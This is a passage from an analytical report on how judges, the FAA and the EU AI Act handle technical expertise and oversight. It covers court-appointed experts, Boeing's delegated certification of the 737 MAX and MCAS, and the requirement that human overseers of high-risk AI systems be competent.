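A survey of 400 state trial judges (Gatowski et al., 2001) suggests that his worry was reasonable. Most of the judges supported the gatekeeping role, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% of error rates. The survey may understate their ability, because a judge who cannot define falsifiability for an interviewer might still notice in court that nobody has tested a claim. The result for error rates is harder to excuse, because a judge who does not know what an error rate means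 cannot tell whether an expert's answer makes sense. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) quotes a judge who once asked an expert for the error rate of his method. The expert said it was zero, because every case he had testified in had ended in a conviction. This judge saw the problem, but one who did not understand the term might have accepted the answer.

### Who picks the expert and who decides

Federal judges can get technical help in several ways, which give the parties different amounts of control.

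| Form of help | Who picks the expert | Can the parties question the expert? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | Yes, before and during the trial | The judge or jury, after weighing all the testimony |
| Technical adviser | The judge | Only if the judge allows it | The judge |
| Special master | The judge, after hearing from the parties | They can present their case to the master and object to the report | The master proposes or makes findings, which the judge reviews |
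| Standing technical committee | Usually the parties, with the judge's approval | It depends on the court's order | The committee monitors and recommends, and the judge settles disputes |

Court-appointed experts serve under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. They are witnesses, so they must tell both sides what they have found, and lawyers for either side can cross-examine them. In most civil cases the parties pay the experts.

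A technical adviser explains the subject to the judge and does not testify. The leading case on such advisers is *Reilly v. United States*. Heather Reilly's birth at a naval hospital in Rhode Island in 1984 left her with severe brain damage, and her parents sued the government. The trial judge had to work out how much she would have earned over her lifetime, and he decided to consult an economist. He recalled in his ruling that he telephoned a professor at Brown University and said only that the case involved the lost earnings of an infant injured at birth. The professor asked whether the infant was Heather Reilly. The judge then chose Arthur Mead of the University of Rhode Island and met him twice, briefly.

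The government did not ask for the economist's name, a written record of his advice or a chance to question him. It complained on appeal, but the court ruled in *Reilly v. U.S.* (1988) that the government had waited too long. The court also held that judges have an inherent power to appoint technical advisers, and that Rule 706 does not apply to an expert who gives no evidence. It expected such appointments to be "hen's teeth rare", a last or near-to-last resort.

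Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a special master does part of the judge's work, such as hearing evidence or calculating damages. A standing technical committee serves for years, typically to check whether a company is obeying a court order.

### Why judges seldom ask

In *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) surveyed federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research office. Of the 431 who replied, 86 (20%) had appointed an expert under Rule 706, and about half of those had done so only once. Yet 87% of the judges who answered a question about usefulness thought such experts could help in at least some cases.

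The researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, and many gave more than one reason:

| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a neutral expert | 14 |
| Difficulty paying the expert | 14 |
| Noticing the need too late | 13 |
| Not knowing about the procedure | 11 |

The first reason is plausible, because a trial can involve technical evidence that the judge understands well. But judges, like research ethics boards, may not notice that they need help, and the parties rarely point it out. In 54 of the 61 cases where the researchers asked whose idea it was to appoint an expert, it was the judge's. Each side has usually paid for experts who support it, so it has little reason to want a neutral one who may not.

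One judge saw the need for a technical adviser only after the trial. He had to decide whether a school for children with multiple disabilities could be built on a site that might lie on an earthquake fault. Leading experts on both sides "had become advocates", and the defendants had not allowed tests that might have settled the question. The judge could have ruled against the plaintiffs for lack of proof but was unwilling to risk the children's safety. He reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed the construction. The expert was useful mainly because he knew which information was missing, and the judge had the power to order someone to get it.

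The researchers sent out their questionnaire in 1988, five years before *Daubert* gave judges a stronger reason to seek help, so the figures may not describe current practice.

### Two panels on breast implants

In the 1990s thousands of women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants, and many claimed that the silicone had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Two federal judges brought in neutral scientists to help assess this claim. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) compares the judges' approaches.

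Robert Jones, a judge in Oregon, had about 70 breast implant cases and faced 25 motions to exclude the plaintiffs' experts. He wanted advice rather than more witnesses, so in 1996 he appointed technical advisers. He asked Richard Jones, a prominent biochemist and his first cousin, to help find them. Neutral candidates were scarce. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists, for example, had publicly endorsed the view that implants did not cause connective tissue disease, so the judge appointed a rheumatologist from Seattle.

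Jones first planned to keep the lawyers away from the advisers. After one plaintiff objected, he gave the advisers written questions, put his communications with them on the record and let the lawyers question them briefly about their reports. Three of the four advisers found little scientific support for the opinions of the women's experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, thought the women's epidemiologists had generally used sound reasoning and methods, but Jones excluded their testimony too.

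Several of the women's lawyers thought that he had contradicted his own adviser. But the two men were partly answering different questions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1996), Jones found that none of the studies showed a high enough risk to prove causation under Oregon law. Suppose that *RR* is the relative risk, the rate of a disease among women with implants divided by the rate among similar women without them. If the implants are responsible for the whole difference, then

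share of cases among women with implants that the implants caused = (*RR* − 1) / *RR*.

A plaintiff in a civil case must show that her claim is more likely true than not, and implants account for more than half of the cases among women who have them only if the relative risk (*RR*) is above 2. If a well-designed study found an *RR* of 1.5, only a third of those cases would be attributable to implants. A judge could rightly hold that such a study did not prove a particular woman's claim, even if an epidemiologist rightly called it sound.

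The national panel was a much larger project. Sam Pointer, a judge in Alabama, was preparing about 27,000 cases for trial in courts across the country. In 1994 he turned down a manufacturer's proposal for a panel because he expected it to be expensive and feared that new research would soon make its findings out of date. Two years later the women's lawyers asked for one. They worried that judges around the country would each appoint their own experts, and some thought a national panel was their last chance of getting the claims before a jury.

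Pointer used a six-member panel to find candidates. The panel members sold their shares in the companies involved. They looked for active researchers, preferably full professors, with no significant ties to the parties and no record of research on implants. They also required each expert to sign a conflict-of-interest form. By September 1996 Pointer had appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist.

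He asked the scientists whether published research gave a basis for concluding that implants cause disease, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with their answer. The second question was particularly useful for a judge without scientific training, who might otherwise mistake one expert's opinion for a consensus. The parties submitted more than 35 feet of documents. In November 1998 the panel reported that the research did not support the claims. Its epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases, and its immunologist found that many of the available studies had poor methods or unsuitable comparison groups. A 1999 review by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, was consistent with the panel's findings.

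Lawyers for both sides then questioned the four scientists on video for eight days. The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* reported that, shortly beforehand, the women's lawyers had accused the rheumatologist, Peter Tugwell, of undisclosed contacts with Bristol-Myers Squibb, one of the defendants. He had asked the company to fund a medical conference on another subject. The instructions on his conflict-of-interest form were to report such changes to the selection panel, which no longer existed. Pointer found that Tugwell's work was unbiased and kept him on, but let the lawyers question him at length about the contacts.

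The panel had a considerable effect on the litigation. Claims that implants had caused disease throughout the body lost much of their value in settlement talks, and several courts cited the report, along with other reviews, when they excluded experts. In one case a judge would not let the jury hear the panel's findings, and the jury awarded $10 million. The judge later overturned the award because it had no reliable scientific basis. The panel's own effect is hard to separate from that of other reviews, which reached similar conclusions at about the same time. The panel also reported late, when the manufacturer Dow Corning had already been bankrupt for more than three years.

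The Oregon advisers took about four months and cost about $76,000, or nearly $1,100 per case. The national panel took three years, though most of its members thought they could have finished in one with firmer deadlines. It cost roughly $2 million, half of it for lawyers to represent the scientists, but only about $75 per case. A panel therefore makes most sense when thousands of cases depend on the same question.

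### Where help becomes delegation

Jones and Pointer both left the final decisions to a judge or jury. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), the Supreme Court limited how much more a judge could hand over. Walter La Buy, a federal judge in Chicago, had a full calendar and two complicated antitrust cases that he expected to take weeks to try. He sent both to a special master to hold the trials and report findings. Under the rule at the time, a judge in a case without a jury had to accept a master's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong.

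The Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold an order cancelling La Buy's referrals, which it said amounted to "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". Rule 53 allowed referrals only in exceptional conditions, and the Court held that neither a crowded calendar nor a complicated case was exceptional. It regarded complexity as a reason to have an experienced judge hear the case rather than a temporary substitute.

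Forty years later, another judge made a similar mistake with a technical question. In 1997 the Justice Department accused Microsoft of breaking an earlier settlement by requiring computer makers to take its web browser with Windows 95. The settlement allowed Microsoft to develop "integrated products", so the case depended largely on whether Windows and the browser were one product. Thomas Penfield Jackson, the trial judge, appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who studied the internet, as special master to propose findings on the facts and the law. Microsoft objected, and in 1998 the federal appeals court in Washington cancelled the appointment. It held that Jackson had to decide the meaning of the settlement himself because that was the central question. The court distinguished this from the accepted practice of appointing a special master to oversee compliance after a judge has decided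 what a company must do.

Since 2003, Rule 53 has required judges to decide afresh any objection to a master's findings of fact, unless the parties agree to a weaker review. A judge may therefore get help finding and explaining information, doing calculations and checking compliance, but must personally decide the main issues in dispute.

Microsoft later accepted a technical committee of the permitted kind. A settlement that took effect in 2002 required it to share technical information with other software companies. The government chose one member of the committee, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The members could inspect Microsoft's source code and interview its staff, but could not testify in court about what they found. The committee worked until 2011.

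### Advice that nobody else hears

The main objection to technical advisers is that they can become the real decision-makers without anyone seeing it, whereas La Buy's referrals were at least public. One judge told Cecil and Willging that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case". A judge who cannot follow the parties' experts may be equally unable to check the adviser, and the parties cannot correct an error the adviser makes in a private conversation with the judge.

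Their survey gives this worry some support. The outcome was consistent with the expert's advice in 51 of 58 cases and contrary to it in only two, which the judges decided on legal grounds. In the other five, the expert gave no recommendation or was one influence among several. In one large case, a court-appointed doctor examined many workers who said their jobs had made them ill, and the juries followed his findings for every worker, whether favorable or not.

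Agreement alone does not show undue influence, since a judge should usually follow good advice. Twenty-one of the judges whose cases ended as the expert advised said that other evidence mattered as much or more. But people's reports of their own independence are not very reliable. Most of these experts also gave reports or testimony that the parties could challenge, so the figures are weak evidence about advisers who speak only to the judge.

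Courts have mainly responded by making the advice visible. In 2002 a federal appeals court set out safeguards, and a second court adopted them almost unchanged two years later, according to a note on antitrust cases by the law firm K&L Gates (2016). Under these safeguards, judges should appoint advisers through a fair and open process and define their duties, preferably in writing. They should also guard against information from outside the case and make clear what the adviser taught them, perhaps through a written report. Jones went further by letting the lawyers question his advisers.

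These safeguards let the parties' own experts look for mistakes in the advice, but they do not give the judge the skill to reject bad advice. This seems to be the best check available, although it depends on having two sides, and in a secret surveillance case even a technical friend of the court cannot fully stand in for the missing side. Openness can also discourage good candidates. One of Jones's advisers, an immunologist, was reluctant to face cross-examination. She agreed to serve after Jones assured her that he did not plan a hearing, though he later held one.

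### Google's technical committee

The largest current experiment with technical help is in the antitrust case against Google. In 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search. In December 2025 he ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors, among other remedies, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee*. The data could reveal what individuals have searched for, so someone has to decide how to protect their privacy without making the data useless. Mehta's order created a five-member technical committee to help. Its members must have expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI, economics and data privacy, according to BestMediaInfo's *Judge Mehta imposes new limits on Google's conduct in U.S. antitrust case*.

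The committee mostly advises the plaintiffs (the Justice Department and a group of states) rather than the judge. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement. The plaintiffs choose the privacy safeguards after consulting the committee, and Google then has six months to put them in place. The committee also recommends security standards for competitors that want the data, and audits those that receive it. The plaintiffs must approve its budget, plans and hires, and Google pays for everything. The committee is therefore less independent of the parties than Pointer's panel was, although Google or the plaintiffs can take a dispute to Mehta.

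He appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026. The Justice Department had chosen Tammy Savage as chair, the states had chosen Gerry Campbell, and Google had chosen John Abowd, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Google wanted the positions to be part-time, with pay similar to that of expert witnesses. Negotiations over contracts, confidentiality and legal protection lasted until 30 March, and the members started work in earnest only after that.

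According to the plaintiffs, by 4 May the committee had set up a legal entity, hired its first staff and picked its last two members. It had asked Google on 2 April for advice on security standards and an interview with a knowledgeable employee, and Google had provided neither. The two sides had not yet agreed on terms for inspecting Google's source code and algorithms. The plaintiffs also reported one faster response, in which Google began supplying documents about its licensing agreements within four days of the committee's demand.

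Mehta later approved the last two members, the Yale professor Dirk Bergemann and the technology executive CJ Saretto (Courthouse News, *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*). The parties then argued about how much Google could know about the committee's work. At a hearing on 23 June, Mehta said the company deserved more information (May, 2026, *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*). In August the parties were still working out when the committee's staff could testify. Wording in a Justice Department (2026) filing would bar the staff from revealing the substance of the committee's deliberations, analysis or recommendations in such testimony.

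Pointer did the opposite when he ordered his panel to hand over even the notes that members had written in the margins of articles. Secrecy is easier to defend in Google's case, because the committee handles trade secrets of several competing companies. But secrecy also makes it harder for Google or its competitors to find a mistake in the committee's reasoning.

Mehta had expected the set-up to take a year, which is partly why he made the order last six years. In May, the plaintiffs estimated that competitors would get their first data in late 2026 or early 2027 at the earliest. The market is changing quickly, and both sides have appealed. At a hearing in April, Mehta was already wondering whether the remedies would need fixes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*. The public record up to August 2026 is mostly about contracts, staffing and access,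 so it gives little evidence on whether the committee leads to better technical decisions.

### A disputed manual and a stalled rule on AI evidence

Judges can also prepare before a case arrives. For more than 30 years, the Federal Judicial Center has published the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which it now produces with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The manual explains subjects such as statistics and epidemiology. It avoids the problem of hidden advice because lawyers can read it too and argue against what it says.

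However, a public manual is easier to put under political pressure. The fourth edition, released in 2025, was the first with a chapter on climate science. On 29 January 2026, more than two dozen Republican state attorneys general asked the center to withdraw the chapter. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reports that about a week later the center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in one sentence that it had done so. *Political Attack* quotes a letter in which 28 of the manual's co-authors protested that judges had lost a carefully reviewed explanation to compare with paid witnesses' claims.

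The National Academies initially kept the chapter on their own website but later removed it while they reviewed how its authors had produced it. Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* reports that the Academies said the review was about their procedures "and not about the validity of climate science". Checking whether the chapter was fair to both sides of current lawsuits is reasonable. But the center removed the chapter within days of a complaint from state officials, and judges cannot tell from a one-sentence letter whether it contained any errors.

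Judges may soon need similar help with AI. A party can already ask a court to accept a program's analysis without calling an expert to explain it. Proposed Rule 707, as drafted in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would require such output to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony, with an exception for basic scientific instruments. The rule would close a loophole, but judges would still have a difficult task because they cannot question a program's output the way they can ask a witness why he thinks his error rate is zero.

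The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, many of them critical. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supports the rule's aims but argues that its wording would encourage unreliable evidence. For example, parties could read the rule as permission to leave out the expert. Other commenters called the draft too broad or warned that it would lead to expensive side disputes.

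In June 2026 the judiciary's standing committee on rules sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the evidence rules committee scheduled a small conference with technical experts and lawyers for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

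## Aircraft certification delegated to the manufacturer

US judges may take expert advice, but they must decide the central questions themselves. Congress, however, lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new aircraft, delegate many of its decisions to qualified private people, including employees of the company seeking approval. A Boeing engineer may therefore approve part of a Boeing design on the government's behalf.

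### How the system works

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, before it can sell a new model. The company must show that the design meets every applicable safety rule, and the FAA or its delegate must then confirm this.

The FAA has used delegates for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees to act for the FAA. Boeing, as an experienced manufacturer, chose and managed its delegates with little FAA involvement.

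According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff in 2020, the FAA meant to delegate certification work on low-risk and well-understood designs and stay directly involved in novel or safety-critical ones. The FAA issues the type certificate itself, but in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

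### How MCAS gained power

In 2011 Boeing faced a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus and decided to update its 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of designing a new plane. The new version, the 737 MAX, had larger engines, and because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, when its nose points well above the oncoming air. Pilots felt the controls slacken during one test, a tightening turn at high speed, where the rules require a smooth response.

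Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software automatically tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because test flights had shown unacceptable behaviour near a stall, when the wings lose lift. MCAS could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with about 0.6 before. It relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time and could activate repeatedly, so one faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down again and again in ordinary flight.

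The danger depended on how fast the pilots reacted, and Boeing assumed they would take four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees within ten. Even before the redesign, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic".

Boeing classified a wrongful activation as "hazardous", one level below catastrophic. Such a failure may have a probability of at most one in ten million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had multiplied two probabilities to meet this limit. One was the chance that the system would fail, and the other was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the plane would be in the relevant flight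 conditions:

P(system failure) × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷, so P(system failure) ≤ 10⁻⁴.

The system could therefore fail a thousand times as often as the limit alone would allow. The reviewers wrote that using the one-in-a-thousand figure this way was not standard practice, because it was meant for choosing test flights. A "catastrophic" classification would have been a bigger problem for Boeing, because under FAA guidance no single failure should have catastrophic results. So the four-second assumption helped to justify relying on one sensor.

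### What the FAA knew

At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the plane's existing speed trim system. According to the notes, emphasising a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's delegates approved the decision. The FAA then focused on changes it considered riskier, such as the engines and landing gear, as reported by AIN (2020), an aviation news service.

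The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, but late in the process it gave final approval back to a unit within Boeing (Insurance Journal, 2020). The FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment said he had not known about MCAS's added power when he recommended the change, according to The Columbian's report on a certification timeline compiled by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans in late 2013, and all 91 by March 2017, when it certified the plane.

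Several important facts never reached the people at the FAA who needed them:

| Fact | Who knew | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing had made MCAS more powerful in 2016 | Boeing and the FAA's test pilots | FAA safety engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training |
| A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond | Boeing, including several delegates | The FAA |
| A failed angle-of-attack sensor could be catastrophic, though Boeing thought this extremely unlikely | Boeing | The FAA |
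| A delegate had questioned whether pilots could counter repeated activations | Boeing | The FAA |

Boeing did not send the FAA documents detailing the 2016 redesign of MCAS, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). On 30 March 2016, hours after the programme's leaders approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed thought the system still worked as first designed. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money.

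On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down during a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who was in the cockpit by chance, recognised what was happening, and the plane landed safely. The next day the same plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. In January 2019 it first analysed MCAS in detail, and several of its engineers said they had never had a full picture of the system before. The resulting report was still under management review on 10 March, when MCAS responded to another false sensor reading on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. The FAA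 grounded the MAX three days later and never finalised its report.

### Skill, information or independence?

There is some evidence that the FAA lacked skill, but it is limited. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. The office oversaw about 1,500 Boeing delegates, or more than 60 per engineer. The FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing model, some of them new to the work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that the FAA had very few experts in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. Such experts might have challenged the four-second assumption.

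But the FAA's engineers could hardly judge a system that nobody had properly described to them. The same reviewers believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. They made this judgement after two crashes, but it is plausible because the main flaw was easy to understand. An engineer who knew that one sensor could repeatedly trigger a powerful system would not have needed rare expertise to ask what would happen if the sensor failed.

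Lack of information is therefore a better explanation. Boeing spread its description of MCAS over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and did not update its certification plans after the redesign. In a 2019 analysis, the FAA concluded that an independent reader of the safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked.

The FAA was partly responsible for this. Its test pilots knew about the added power but did not tell the colleagues assessing the system's safety. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021), citing a later inspector general's review, reported that the agency also relied on Boeing to identify which changes were significant. The FAA could choose what to examine directly, but it based that choice largely on the applicant's descriptions.

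Boeing had a milder version of the problem in the phone-records case, where no one at the National Security Agency understood the whole system. The MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly, but others at Boeing did know, including some of the FAA's delegates.

This makes the delegates' independence important. They depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion, and the company's procedures limited their contact with the FAA. A delegate with a concern first had to try to resolve it within Boeing's unit. Delegates could contact the agency directly only to clarify an accepted method of showing compliance, and afterwards had to summarize the conversation for the unit. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the delegates who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen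 if they reported it.

It is less clear that pressure silenced the delegates who knew about MCAS. The international reviewers saw signs of undue pressure on the MAX programme, but Insurance Journal reported that the problems the inspector general found during those years did not relate directly to the plane. In 2016 at least one delegate asked within Boeing whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. Boeing looked into it, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. No rule required anyone to report the concern to the FAA.

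The delegates' job was to check compliance with the rules, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX complied. A braver delegate might have called the FAA anyway, but a duty to report serious doubts would have been more reliable. The best-supported explanation is therefore that the FAA lacked information because it had delegated close inspection to Boeing employees who did not have to pass on what they learned.

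FAA staff also faced pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes senior FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's experts, including in a dispute over the MAX's rudder cables. In that dispute, the experts understood the problem but could not change the decision. In an FAA-commissioned survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of the aviation safety staff surveyed replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

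### The case for delegation

The FAA would need many more engineers to do without delegates. If Boeing's 1,500 delegates each spent only a fifth of their time on FAA work, replacing them would take 300 full-time staff, and the oversight office had 24 engineers. New recruits would also know less about Boeing's planes than the people who build them. Most aviation authorities delegate for similar reasons. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not by itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved.

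Supporters can also point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. In August 2018, two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA boasted that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years.

These figures show that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not that delegation makes it safe, because they also reflect better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control. The FAA did not fully introduce ODA until 2009, so companies had certified many of the planes in service under earlier arrangements.

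Direct FAA involvement does not guarantee a safe design either. The agency set nine special conditions for the lithium batteries in Boeing's 787, but still had to ground the plane in January 2013 after two of the batteries produced fire or smoke. The FAA can't examine every part of an airliner closely, but it can keep responsibility for reviewing the few systems whose failure could bring the plane down, if it can identify them without relying on the manufacturer.

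### The 2020 law and what has changed since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions for large aircraft respond directly to the MAX:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the pilots, and explain how it can fail.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates the safety review, except for routine tasks.
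- The FAA must approve new delegates and assign its own safety advisers to them. Neither the agency nor the company may stop a delegate from contacting FAA staff.
- Supervisors at a manufacturer may not interfere with delegates' work for the FAA, and can be fined if they do.

The first two rules would have covered MCAS and the four-second assumption, and would probably have brought both to the FAA's attention if Boeing had obeyed them. But the law left delegates on the company's payroll. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit, reducing the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay.

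The FAA had already taken back some authority in 2020, when it recertified the MAX without delegating the findings of compliance for the design changes, according to HSToday. Those changes addressed the single sensor and the repeated commands, which the FAA (2022) lists among the safety issues. However, Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests for the recertification, which measured how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure.

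Other reforms have been slow. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations. The FAA accepted them all, but the deadlines for many were almost five years away. The inspector general's office lists two as still open. One is to update the rule on modified versions of older planes, which had allowed Boeing to certify parts of the MAX to older standards.

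The FAA also took back the final check on individual planes. Every new plane needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing had left out the bolts that hold it in place. The FAA then limited MAX production. A later inspector general's audit found weaknesses in the agency's oversight of 737 and 787 production, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office (*Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*).

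The FAA has since given some of this authority back. It renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025, and from 29 September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 planes, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. This gives the FAA a rough way to test the delegates. If the planes are similar from week to week, Boeing's delegates should find about as many faults as the FAA's inspectors do.

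## The EU AI Act's rule that overseers be competent

Boeing's delegates understood aircraft but depended on Boeing for their pay. The European Union's AI Act also relies largely on people who work for the organisation they check, but it requires that organisation to give them the skill and power to do the job.

The rule applies to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in the Act's Annex III, includes systems for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The second is AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market the "provider", and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

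### What the law requires

Providers have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
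- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Together, the two articles address an approver's lack of skill, information and power. Neither mentions time, although a regulator could treat enough working hours as part of the necessary support.

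The Act does not generally require a person to approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 instead requires a person who can intervene. If that person does nothing, the output normally stands, just as if they had approved it. The EU's data protection law is stricter in one respect, because its Article 22 restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing.

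Article 14(5) does require prior human approval for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose that each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm a given false match only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Checking separately stops one person from copying the other, but a strong resemblance in the photograph could still fool both, and the figure could then be as high as 20%.

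The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the second checker where one is most needed.

Police who use such a system on recorded material to search for a particular suspect need a different approval, from a judge or an administrative authority. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification from objective facts linked to the crime. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data. Article 26 requires competence of the deployer's overseers but not of this authority, which could face the same difficulty as the American magistrates who ruled on cell-site simulators.

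### When the duties begin

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the systems in Annex III. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of either article.

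The Omnibus also keeps a large exemption. A system on the market before the new date falls under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. New copies of the same model are exempt too, so a private employer could apparently start using an old, unchanged hiring system in 2029 without having to appoint a competent overseer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

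A separate training duty once required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to support its development, but no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) remains stricter because it requires overseers to have the necessary competence.

### A recruiter and a ranking

*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes a hiring system that fits the rule well. Applicants record answers to interview questions. One part of the system transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person from 0 to 100 on how well they fit the job.

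A recruiter who oversees this system has to know what the score predicts and how the system can go wrong. For example, the transcription may be less accurate for people with a strong accent, which could lower their scores even when their answers are good. The training data may reflect the preferences of whoever judged earlier applicants.

The provider must supply much of this information. Its instructions must describe the system's accuracy, known limits and oversight measures and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the legal text into questions for such companies. One is whether overseers can correct a misread application or adjust a ranking at any time, or only in exceptional cases defined in advance.

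Even a well-informed recruiter may check the wrong interviews. Suppose that 400 people apply and each recorded interview lasts ten minutes. Watching them all would take about 67 hours, so she watches only the 20 with the highest scores. She may notice a weak applicant who scored too high, but she won't find a strong applicant ranked 200th.

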